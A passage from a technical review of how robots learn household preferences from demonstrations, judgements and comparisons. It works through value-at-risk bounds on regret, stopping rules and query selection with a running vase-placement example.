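Thirty people also tried the system, answering up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR then chose correctly in 84.0% of situations like those it had asked about and 87.3% of less familiar ones. The system that kept the transcript scored 69.5% and 85.3%, and only the first difference between the two systems was statistically significant. CLIPR scored about ten points higher in the same situations with a simulated user, so real people are probably harder to learn from.

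All but one of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, even though the system got about one choice in seven wrong. This can happen because people reading a list of sensible rules can judge whether each one sounds right but may not notice what is missing, and they can easily overlook small changes in meaning. In a published interview excerpt, a user asked the robot to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule was to avoid it after lunch, which would rule out a coffee at 1 pm for someone who had already eaten.

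The prompt also requires the language model to rate its confidence in each choice from 1 to 10. In an illustrative example, the model gives a 9 and an 8. Hyk and Saisubramanian don't compare these ratings with how often the choices were right, so a robot would have no basis for treating a 9 as a 90% chance of being right. The ratings would need to be calibrated before a robot could use them to decide when to ask for help. The paper leaves explicit uncertainty about preferences to future work.

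### Learning from one demonstration without a written rule

Some preferences are hard to put into words. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or that the jars should be pushed to one side of the fridge. He suggests that a single demonstration is close to an ideal way to specify a task, because it shows exactly what to do at every moment. But a demonstration also records what the person did by accident, in the same detail as what they intended.

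Several robot models released in 2026 take a demonstration as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and learn from it with no further training. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Rewolucja w robotyce?*, reports that GEN-1.5, from the company Generalist AI, attempts a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. A week later, Skild AI released S1, which follows human videos more than ten minutes long. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *硅谷今日最热具身模型！不用后训练，看一遍就学会*, S1 has made pancakes, brewed coffee and repotted a plant. It succeeded at 66% of tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 9% for models that take instructions in words. Matching S1 by conventional fine-tuning would take about 380 demonstrations.

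These figures measure whether the robot completed the task, which it can do without knowing why the person performed the task a certain way. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), separates the ability to move from the ability to work out what a task requires. A packing robot may be able to grasp every part but still need a demonstration to learn the packing order. It may also put an object in the right place but break a requirement to hold it by the handle.

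There is some evidence that such models use the demonstration to select the goal as well as the movements. The system in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) uses a model trained on general numerical data and no robot data. It completed the demonstrated goal in 75.6% of trials, and different demonstrations led the same model to pursue different goals. However, *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a 2026 finding that one demonstration brings no overall improvement when a language model controls the robot directly.

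A robot can pursue the goal in a demonstration without inferring the preference behind it. Huang and colleagues propose testing whether a robot's behaviour changes appropriately when only the teaching changes. For example, a researcher could show two copies of a model the same first placement, with the cup in cell 5 and the vase in cell 6. In the second placement, the cup would be in cell 8 for both copies, but the vase would be in cell 6 for the first copy and cell 9 for the second. If the cup is then moved to cell 3, the first copy should put the vase in cell 6 and the second should put it in cell 4. Either answer would fit the first placement alone, and if a model outputs only movements, the person can't tell that it is guessing.

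## Measuring how wrong the robot could be

A robot can't calculate its regret directly, because that takes the person's true reward function. But it can calculate what the regret would be under each reward function it still considers possible. Brown and Niekum turned this into a practical procedure:

1. Pick the policy to check, usually the best one for the most probable reward function.
2. Draw a reward function from the posterior.
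3. Find the best policy for that reward function, and subtract the value of the robot's policy from the value of the best one. The difference is the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and read off a high quantile.

This quantile is called the value-at-risk, a term from finance. At level α, it is the smallest number z for which the probability of a loss of z or less is at least α. If the 95% value-at-risk is 3, the probability of a loss above 3 is at most 5% under the posterior.

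Any method can produce the policy, since the procedure only scores it. The person's demonstrations don't have to be perfect, because step 3 compares the robot's policy with the best policy for each reward function, not with what the person did.

### Losses in the vase example

With only three rules, the robot can calculate the value-at-risk exactly. Suppose it follows rule A (centre) while the cup stands in cell 8, so it puts the vase in cell 6. The loss is the distance, in cells, from the vase to the nearest place the person would accept. This is 0 if the person's rule is A or C (anywhere), and 3 if it is B, because the vase then belongs in cell 9.

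| Demonstrations | Probability of a 3-cell loss | Average loss | 95% value-at-risk | 99% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in 5, vase in 6 | 0.476 | 1.43 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, twice | 0.497 | 1.49 | 3 | 3 |
| Cup in 5, then in 8; vase in 6 both times | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0 | 3 |

The repeated demonstration leaves the value-at-risk unchanged and slightly raises the average loss, because some of rule C's probability shifts to rule B. The varied demonstration lowers the 95% value-at-risk to 0. The 99% value-at-risk is still 3, because the probability of no loss is only 98.9%.

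Someone therefore has to choose the level by deciding how much risk to accept. A household might choose 95% for a plastic vase and 99% for an heirloom. A worst-case rule would be useless here because the probability of rule B never quite reaches zero, so the worst case stays at 3 cells however many demonstrations the person gives.

A quantile can also jump when the evidence barely changes. If the person had given only the demonstration with the cup in cell 8, rule B would have a probability of 0.00999, and the 99% value-at-risk would be 0. Adding the demonstration with the cup in cell 5 raises that probability to 0.01088 and the value-at-risk to 3, even though the extra placement fits the centre rule perfectly.

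### Correcting for a limited sample

With thirteen weights instead of three rules, the robot has to estimate the 95% value-at-risk from a sample of losses. The obvious estimate, the 95th smallest of 100 sampled losses, reaches the true value only 38% of the time, because a sample can miss some of the bad cases by chance. The robot needs to use a rank high enough to make an underestimate unlikely.

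Call the true value-at-risk v, and suppose that losses vary continuously. Each sampled loss then falls below v with probability α. The number of samples below v follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The jth smallest loss is at least v whenever no more than j − 1 samples fall below v, so

P(jth smallest loss ≥ v) = the sum, for i from 0 to j − 1, of C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

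where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N.

Take N = 100, α = 0.95 and j = 99. The 99th smallest loss is too low only if fewer than two samples land at or above v. The probability that none do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. The probability that exactly one does is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.031. That leaves 0.963. The other ranks work out as follows:

| Rank of the loss among 100 | Probability that it is at least the true 95% value-at-risk |
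|---|---|
| 95th | 38% |
| 96th | 56% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th | 99% |

The 99th smallest loss is the first to give at least 95% confidence. Trinh and colleagues' derivation requires the 99th, and the formula in their appendix gives it, but the formula in their main text gives the 98th.

The level α describes uncertainty about what the person wants, given the demonstrations, while the confidence reflects only random variation in sampling and improves as the robot draws more samples. With the 495 samples left under Brown and Niekum's settings, the robot can use the 479th-smallest loss, which is close to the 97th percentile of the sample instead of the 99th. Higher levels need larger samples. At the 99% level, the largest of 100 losses reaches the true 99th percentile only 63% of the time, and the robot needs at least 299 samples for 95% confidence.

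When many losses are equal, the bound still holds but becomes looser than necessary. Suppose the robot drew 100 rules from the posterior after the varied demonstrations. Two draws of rule B would be enough to put a loss of 3 in 99th place, which happens about 30% of the time, even though the true 95% value-at-risk is 0. With a thousand draws, this would almost never happen.

The derivation assumes independent samples, so a hundred consecutive steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo contain much less information than the formula supposes.

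### How tight the bounds are

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random worlds, each a nine-by-nine grid with eight types of terrain. The robot had to use demonstrations to infer the penalty for each terrain. Because they had generated the true penalties, Brown and Niekum could check whether the robot's real loss stayed below the bound. They also calculated a bound that Syed and Schapire had proved in 2008.

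| Bound on the loss | After 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | Worlds in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With the rewards and discount factor in these worlds, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound rules out no possible loss even after nine demonstrations. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 95% value-at-risk after one.

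Syed and Schapire's bound, however, holds for every reward function that the features can express, however badly it explains the demonstrations. It needs no prior, but it depends on how precisely the robot can estimate the demonstrator's average behaviour. The Bayesian bound is tighter because it gives little weight to reward functions that the demonstrations make improbable, so it relies on the prior and the model of how people act. Both were sound in this test, because Brown and Niekum drew the true costs from the same uniform distribution that the robot used as its prior. The 98% figure therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but guarantees nothing if the person's rule lies outside the hypothesis space.

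A driving simulation shows why it helps to consider which rewards are probable. From one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps, the robot had to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, another ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Their 95% value-at-risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which correctly ranked them from safest to most dangerous.

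Brown and Niekum also tried a worst-case bound, which puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstration. It ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the bound penalized the safe policy more for preferring one lane than it penalized the other policies for collisions.

### What value-at-risk hides

A 95% value-at-risk puts no limit on the losses in the remaining 5%. Suppose the robot has seen the varied demonstrations, and the cup is in cell 10 instead of cell 8. If the person holds rule B, the vase will be 5 cells out of place instead of 3, but the 95% value-at-risk is 0 in both cases.

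Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, weighted by probability. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". With the cup in cell 8, the worst 5% includes the 1.09% in which rule B holds and another 3.91% in which the loss is 0. The average loss is 3 × 0.0109 / 0.05, or 0.65 cells. With the cup in cell 10, it rises to 1.09 cells.

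For a smooth distribution, one can simply average every loss beyond the value-at-risk. That fails for a posterior made of separate rules or samples. In the vase example, the only loss above 0 is 3, so the simple average would be 3 cells and would ignore how improbable that loss is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a definition that works for any distribution. Written for losses, it is

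conditional value-at-risk = the smallest value, over all numbers σ, of σ + (the average of max(0, loss − σ)) / (1 − α).

The vase example gives 0.65 when σ = 0 and 3 when σ = 3. Values of σ between 0 and 3 give results between 0.65 and 3, so the answer is 0.65.

Conditional value-at-risk also avoids the jump in the earlier example. The extra demonstration moved the 99% value-at-risk from 0 to 3, but it moved the 99% conditional value-at-risk only from 2.997 to 3.

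Checking the value-at-risk of each piece separately can also miss a risk to the table as a whole. Suppose a robot places eight pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of being three cells out. The 95% value-at-risk of each piece is 0, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 7.7%, so the 95% value-at-risk of the whole table is 3 cells. Conditional value-at-risk avoids this problem. It is 0.6 cells for each piece, which adds up to 4.8, and about 3.2 for the whole table, so the sum of the separate figures is a safe upper limit.

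Majumdar and Pavone make this property one of six axioms for a sensible measure of risk. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and argue that two robots operating together should never need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, excludes value-at-risk from the "coherent" measures because it breaks this rule. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee of banking regulators replaced value-at-risk with conditional value-at-risk in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

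Value-at-risk is still easier to estimate from a small sample. The binomial argument works for any distribution of losses, because it depends only on how many losses fall on each side of a threshold. No argument this general can limit an average, since a single case missing from the sample could be arbitrarily bad. With a sample of 100 draws, the 95% conditional value-at-risk is estimated as the average of the five largest losses. In the vase example, about a third of such samples would contain no draw of rule B, and the estimate would be 0.

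### When the demonstrations are enough

A bound on regret can tell a robot when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues call the demonstrations D sufficient when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α,

where ε is the largest regret the person will tolerate. This is the same as requiring the value-at-risk at level α to be no more than ε. The robot recalculates the bound after each demonstration and asks for another if the bound is above ε.

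To set ε, the person needs a scale that means something, and raw regret depends on the arbitrary size of the rewards. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the robot's regret by that of a policy that acts at random:

normalised regret = (value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of a random policy).

A normalised regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than chance. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the normalised regret.

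If the cup is in cell 8 and the person holds rule B, a vase placed in a random cell is 3.5 cells out on average, so the robot's error of 3 cells gives a normalised regret of 0.85. At a threshold of 0.3 and a level of 95%, the robot would ask for another demonstration after the first one and after an identical second one, but would stop after the varied one. Under rule C, a random placement also has no regret, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The natural choice is to count that as zero regret.

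The result depends on which configurations the robot expects. Suppose the cup stands in cell 5 on nine evenings out of ten and in cell 8 on the tenth. If rule B is true, the robot's average loss is 0.3 cells, compared with 2.8 for random placement, so its normalised regret is 0.11. The robot would stop after the first demonstration, even though there is a 48% chance that it would misplace the vase by three cells every tenth evening. A person who cares about the tenth evening needs a limit on the regret in each configuration, not only on the average.

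Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. Under the validation rule, it sets aside one in every three to seven demonstrations, depending on the setting, and stops when its policy predicts all of those correctly. Both rules can stop the robot too early if the demonstrations are repetitive. For example, if a person keeps putting the vase in cell 6 with the cup in cell 5, the centre rule never changes and predicts every placement, so the robot would stop under both stopping rules.

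The researchers used four simulated domains:

- Gridworld: the robot crosses different types of terrain to reach a goal.
- Driving: it chooses lanes on a road with traffic and rough patches.
- Lunar Lander: it lands a spacecraft.
- Lavaworld: it moves smoothly towards a goal while avoiding a pit of lava.

The first two have a limited number of states, and a demonstration is the best action in one state. The other two are continuous, and a demonstration is a whole trajectory. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. They scored each rule with the F1 measure, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its true regret is below the threshold and never stops when it is above.

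In the two discrete domains, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer than the regret rule, with a median difference of 12%, but it often stopped when the policy was poor. In the continuous domains, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. It was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule, but not significantly more accurate than the validation rule.

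Letting the robot choose where it wanted the next demonstration reduced the number it needed in the discrete domains by about 13%.

Trinh and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations the older bounds would require for the same thresholds in gridworlds, with 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Abbeel and Ng (2004) | Syed and Schapire (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,624,056 | 3,654,126 |
| 0.3 | 180,451 | 406,014 |
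| 0.5 | 64,963 | 146,166 |

In both bounds, the number of demonstrations grows with the inverse square of the threshold, so making the threshold five times as strict requires 25 times as many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound also grows with the number of features, and it exceeds Syed and Schapire's only when there are more than nine features.

If a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, the person can ask for a minimum improvement over it instead of a maximum regret. The robot stops when a lower bound on the improvement is high enough. For required improvements of 20% to 60%, this version had F1 scores of at least 0.95. However, its scale is less robust because it divides the improvement by the value of the old policy, so adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage.

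### Imperfect demonstrators and real users

Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by replacing some of the simulated demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The robot remained more than 95% accurate at judging whether it had seen enough demonstrations until about 30% of them were suboptimal. Its rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. Stopping too early is the more serious error, so 20% is the better guide to how much noise the method tolerates.

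The researchers then recruited 11 people to teach a simulated robot in the gridworld and driving tasks. Participants taught a reward function they were given in the gridworld and wrote their own from a list of features in the driving task. They gave demonstrations one at a time until the robot stopped, then rated its policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which stopping rule it had used. The regret rule had a threshold of 0.3 and a level of 95%.

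| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reductions in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With 11 participants, the study can't establish that people preferred the policies from the regret rule, or that they were equally happy with all three.

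The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these participants than it had in simulation, even though 14% of their demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suggest the number fell because people chose informative states, whereas the simulated teacher chose states at random. But unlike a person setting a table, the participants worked from reward functions built on the same features that the robot used.

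Checking the bound after every demonstration gives the robot more chances to stop too early. With 100 samples, each check has up to a 4% chance of underestimating the value-at-risk. If the true value is just above the threshold for ten checks in a row, and the errors are independent, the robot has about a 31% chance of stopping wrongly at one of them. Drawing more samples at each check reduces this risk but takes more computing.

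### Guarantees about when the robot will stop

The person can't tell from the stopping rule how long the teaching will take. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed to find a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the sufficiency condition with α = 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the robot chooses the state for each demonstration and that the person follows the softmax model with a known β. Earlier guarantees for robots that choose their own demonstrations assumed that the person never errs.

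The argument is that as long as no policy meets the target, there is some state in which a demonstration will, on average, give the robot at least a certain amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually reach the target. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives

expected number ≤ 4h · A²(A − 1)³S / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where h is the initial uncertainty, A the number of actions and S the number of states.

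The vase example has eleven cells, eleven cup positions and three equally probable rules, so h = log 3. With β = 4.5, γ close to 0, ε = 0.5 on the scale where the correct cell is worth 1, and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 150 million demonstrations, although two well-chosen ones are enough. The theorem proves that the teaching will end, but its limit is too far above the number needed to help anyone plan it. In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues reached a target of ε = δ = 0.1 on a ten-by-ten grid within 50 queries, each for a single action.

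*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for one family of methods, the excess mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the learner's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The result also covers learners that can't represent the true reward, but the excess is then relative to the best reward they can represent. The rate alone doesn't determine how large the error is after three demonstrations.

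A robot may also have to infer what it must avoid, such as touching the centrepiece. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns a constraint at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence that the user chooses. The method can also check whether the available demonstrations are enough to reach that confidence and an acceptable level of performance. The check needs the performance requirement because a robot could satisfy even the strictest constraint by never moving.

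### Faster estimates of the posterior

All these bounds require a sample from the posterior, which is slow to draw when a task has many steps. Trinh and colleagues list the repeated sampling among their method's main limitations. Several methods from 2026 avoid it by training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but if the approximation is too narrow, the robot would underestimate its possible losses and stop too early.

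*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this on 100 random grids. Each method gave an interval that should contain a state's true reward 90% of the time. The intervals from a slow sampler contained it 89% of the time, those from the paper's new method 90%, and those from AVRIL, a fast method from 2021, only 52%. AVRIL ties its rewards to a single estimate of each action's value, so it leaves out the uncertainty about those values.

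*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL's framework to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and interruptions together. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, and all of them update one posterior. In the likelihood for interruptions, for example, the probability that a person presses "stop" rises as the robot's recent mistakes add up. Combining feedback could settle questions that placements alone leave open, but before a robot used the posterior for a regret bound, someone would need to check that it isn't as overconfident as AVRIL's.

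*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a program that lets a robot update its estimate of a person's reward with little computation after asking them to compare two options. The program trains a reward network on a few answers and records how the network's parameters change during training. It keeps only the main directions of change, represents its uncertainty along them as a normal distribution, and updates that distribution after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard formula for revising estimates. It treats every other direction as certain, so if the person's true reward lies in one of those directions, the sample will omit the losses it would cause.

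A method with accurate 90% intervals can still be unreliable further into the tails. In its grid experiments, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also tested policies chosen to do well in the worst 10% of cases. In those cases, the policy from the slow sampler averaged 62.1 and the one from the new method 49.7, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy 100. The paper suggests that its approximation is less accurate in the tail of the posterior than at the mean. Value-at-risk depends on the tail, so if a robot uses a fast posterior to decide when to stop, that posterior needs to be tested at the level the robot will use, such as 95% or 99%.

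## Choosing what to ask the person next

When the value-at-risk is above the threshold, the robot needs more information, but some requests would waste the person's time. In the vase example, a second demonstration with the cup in cell 5 gave the robot almost no new information, while one with the cup in cell 8 removed nearly all its uncertainty. The robot can use its posterior to work out which active query (a demonstration, judgement or answer it chooses to ask for) would help most.

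### Asking about the riskiest table

For table setting, Brown and colleagues have the robot look for the configuration in which it could make the largest mistake. The person gives one demonstration, and the robot then goes through these steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and take the most probable one as the best guess.
2. Imagine a number of new configurations, each with one object moved to a random place.
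3. In each configuration, find the best spot under the best guess and under every sampled reward function, and use the distances between them to calculate the 95% value-at-risk.
4. Ask the person to place the item in the configuration with the highest value-at-risk.
5. Add the placement to the data and update the posterior. Stop if the highest value-at-risk is now below the threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

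The loss here is a distance, so the person can set the threshold in centimetres. For tasks without a natural unit, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, which turns the threshold into a percentage.

After the first vase demonstration, with the cup in cell 5 and the vase in cell 6, rules A (centre) and B (right of the cup) each have a probability of 0.476. Suppose the robot takes A as its best guess.

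| Cup in cell | Vase under A | Vase under B | 95% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

The robot therefore asks where the vase goes when the cup is in cell 10. If the person puts the vase in cell 6, the probability of rule A rises to 0.979, and if they put it in cell 11, rule B gets the same probability. Either answer reduces the 95% value-at-risk to 0 for every cup position, and the robot stops asking. If the person puts the vase in cell 3, the probabilities of A and B fall to 0.34 each and that of rule C (anywhere) rises from 0.05 to 0.31, so the robot has to ask again.

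The method accounts for how large an error could be but not how often the configuration occurs, so a household that never leaves a cup at the end of the table would get the same question.

### The table-setting experiment

Brown and colleagues tested the method on the two preferences described earlier: a vase in the centre of a table with four other objects, and a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. Before each query, the robot generated 50 configurations and chose the riskiest to ask about. In a second version, used for comparison, the robot asked about a random configuration. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times and measured the placement error on 200 random test configurations.

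The robot made smaller errors when it asked about the riskiest configuration. The 95% value-at-risk stayed above the robot's actual worst error and moved closer to it as the number of demonstrations grew. Fifty candidates are probably enough, since there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is among the riskiest 5% of all configurations.

Brown and colleagues wrote a reward function for each preference and had a computer answer the queries with demonstrations generated from it, so they didn't have to rearrange a real table for every query. They used the physical robot only to test the learned weights, by having it place objects in a variety of test configurations. Because no person answered the queries, the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with them.

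### Risk and uncertainty

A robot could instead ask wherever it is most unsure what the person would do. Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, one with 90–10 odds has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose the vase is equally likely to belong in cell 6 or cell 7 in one configuration, while in another it has a 90% chance of belonging in cell 6 and a 10% chance of belonging in cell 11. A robot that chooses questions by entropy asks about the first configuration, where its worst error is one cell, while a robot that uses the 95% value-at-risk asks about the second, where it could be off by five cells.

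Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated grids. In one example, the robot had seen one demonstration and did not know the values of the blue and yellow cells. With the entropy method, its second query was about another state next to a blue cell. But every route from that side of the grid crossed blue, so the answer couldn't change what the robot should do. With the risk-aware method, the robot asked about a state next to a yellow cell, which it could avoid. The risk-aware method also reduced the robot's loss faster on random eight-by-eight grids with 48 features.

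In another test, the robot acted out a path of eight steps and a simulated teacher marked the good and bad parts. ARC, a method with a more thorough measure of uncertainty, chose paths by how much the robot expected to learn about the reward function. It reduced the loss more per query than the risk-aware method, but took 866 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. In the table-setting experiment, Brown and colleagues compared their method only with random queries, so the evidence that risk is a better guide than entropy comes from the grid experiments.

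### Letting the person judge

A robot can also do the task itself and ask whether the result is acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses this approach to learn rules about order. The robot keeps a posterior over specifications written in linear temporal logic. For each way of setting the table, it adds up the probabilities of all the specifications that would be satisfied, then carries out the way whose total is closest to 0.5.

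In one example, the robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate, and considers two specifications. Both forbid placing the fork and require placing the bowl. The stricter one, which has a probability of 0.3, also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl.

| What the robot does | Probability that it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Places the plate, then the bowl | 1.0 |
| Places only the bowl | 0.7 |
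| Places the fork | 0 |

The robot places only the bowl. If the person accepts this, the stricter specification is almost certainly wrong, and if the person rejects it, the looser one almost certainly is. A robot designed only to avoid mistakes would place the plate and then the bowl every time, and would never learn whether the plate is optional.

The same approach could have shown whether the fork must be placed before the spoon, which more demonstrations in the same order could not. If the robot places the spoon first and asks whether that is acceptable, one answer can eliminate the false rule.

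Shah and colleagues tested the method in the simulated navigation task described earlier, with up to five points and five threats. The robot received two demonstrations and then asked for one to six judgements. In a second condition it performed random actions and asked about those, and in a third it received further demonstrations instead of judgements. All three conditions gave the robot the same total number of examples. The researchers repeated the test 200 times for each number of queries, with a new specification each time.

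When the robot asked the teacher to judge executions it was uncertain about, it inferred specifications closer to the true one than with either alternative, and the gap widened with more examples. The robot that received only demonstrations became about as confident as the robot that chose its queries but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that several identical demonstrations led it to give too much weight to an overly strict rule. The conditions were favourable because they drew the true specifications from the robot's own prior and the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

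Twenty-seven people then taught a real robot to set a table with five pieces. In the first task, the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, while the knife and fork could go down at any time. In the second, the dinner plate had to go down before the bowl, the knife and fork were optional, and the robot had to leave out the small plate. Fifteen people taught the first task in person. The study then moved online because of the pandemic, and six people taught each task by commanding the robot remotely. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three attempts by the robot, which then set the table three more times as a test.

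| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Median similarity to the true specification | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| True specification ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top-ranked specification wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |

The paper's introduction gives an average similarity of 0.86 over both tasks, while the results section gives a median of 0.83. None of the robots made a mistake in the test, even though 11 of them had ranked a wrong specification first. An overly strict specification can still produce an acceptable table, as with the extra fork clause. The study had no group that gave five demonstrations instead, so it doesn't show that the judgements helped these participants.

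### Comparing two options

In a pairwise comparison, the robot shows two ways of doing a task and the person picks the better one. The answer gives the robot at most 1 bit of information, but the person can convey more by placing an object. If a vase is equally likely to belong in any of eleven cells, a careful person can identify the right one with a single placement, whereas it can take four yes-or-no answers. The choice of comparison therefore matters a good deal.

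One popular method, volume removal, looks for two options that the person is equally likely to choose. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could answer. The researchers prove that two identical options are an optimal question by this standard, and argue that the method works in practice because the computer usually fails to find that optimum.

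They propose choosing the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function).

H is the entropy. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the person can answer with confidence, whatever they want. A question scores well only if it meets both conditions.

Suppose the robot asks a person to choose between two pictures of a table, both with the cup in cell 10. If the vase is in cell 6 in one picture and cell 11 in the other, the softmax formula with β = 4.5 gives a person who holds rule A a 99% chance of picking cell 6, and a person who holds rule B the same chance of picking cell 11. Asked after the first demonstration, this question has an information gain of 0.87 bits. If the vase is instead in cell 1 in one picture and cell 2 in the other, both pictures are wrong under A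 and B and fine under C, so everyone chooses at random and the gain is 0. Volume removal still rates the two questions equally.

Information gain is also higher for large differences if people make small errors more often than large ones. Suppose the value of a placement falls by 1 for every cell of error, and β = 1. With the cup in cell 6, the placements under rules A and B are one cell apart, and the person picks the right picture 73% of the time. With the cup in cell 10, they are five cells apart, and the person picks correctly 99% of the time. If A and B are the only candidates and equally probable, the gain rises from 0.16 to 0.94 bits, so the riskiest configuration is also the most informative in this case.

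In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) tested the two methods with 15 people in simulation and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in both simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

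The 2020 paper also allows an "About Equal" answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation. For the vase, this answer would help identify rule C, because a person who doesn't mind where the vase goes could say so instead of picking a picture at random.

The robot looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper includes a proof that this shortcut does only slightly worse than the best sequence, but the 2020 paper says that information gain has no such guarantee when each question depends on the answers so far.

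Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. A demonstration that the robot didn't choose is equally informative at any time, but the robot can choose better comparisons after it has seen a demonstration. In simulated driving, a robot with one demonstration and 10 comparisons had learned as much as a robot with 30 comparisons and no demonstration. But a robot arm that is hard to steer learned more slowly with three poor demonstrations than with one.

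### Differences that matter

Information gain has the same weakness as entropy if it measures what the robot learns about the reward function as a whole. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on telling them apart. Their robot groups reward functions that agree on something the designer cares about, such as how they rank the available behaviours, and asks only about differences between groups. This method outperformed ordinary information gain in three sets of experiments, including one with an assistive robot that had to transfer what it learned to a new setting.

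*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a comparison that takes the size of the mistake into account. The robot considers pairs of reward functions and finds the best behaviour for each. It then shows the person the two behaviours for which this product is largest:

P(first reward) × P(second reward) × (loss if the robot confuses them, added up in both directions).

For rules A and B, the product is 0.476 × 0.476 × 6 = 1.36 with the cup in cell 8, and 2.27 with the cup in cell 10. The robot would therefore choose the same configuration as in Brown and colleagues' method, but the person would only have to pick between two pictures.

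Bajgar and colleagues use one criterion for learning the reward function and another for improving the policy. In their gridworlds, each criterion matched or beat earlier methods at its own aim. The two aims often coincide, though. In a preliminary gridworld study, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), choosing informative demonstrations both reduced the robot's uncertainty and improved its policy.

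### Asking about what the person overlooked
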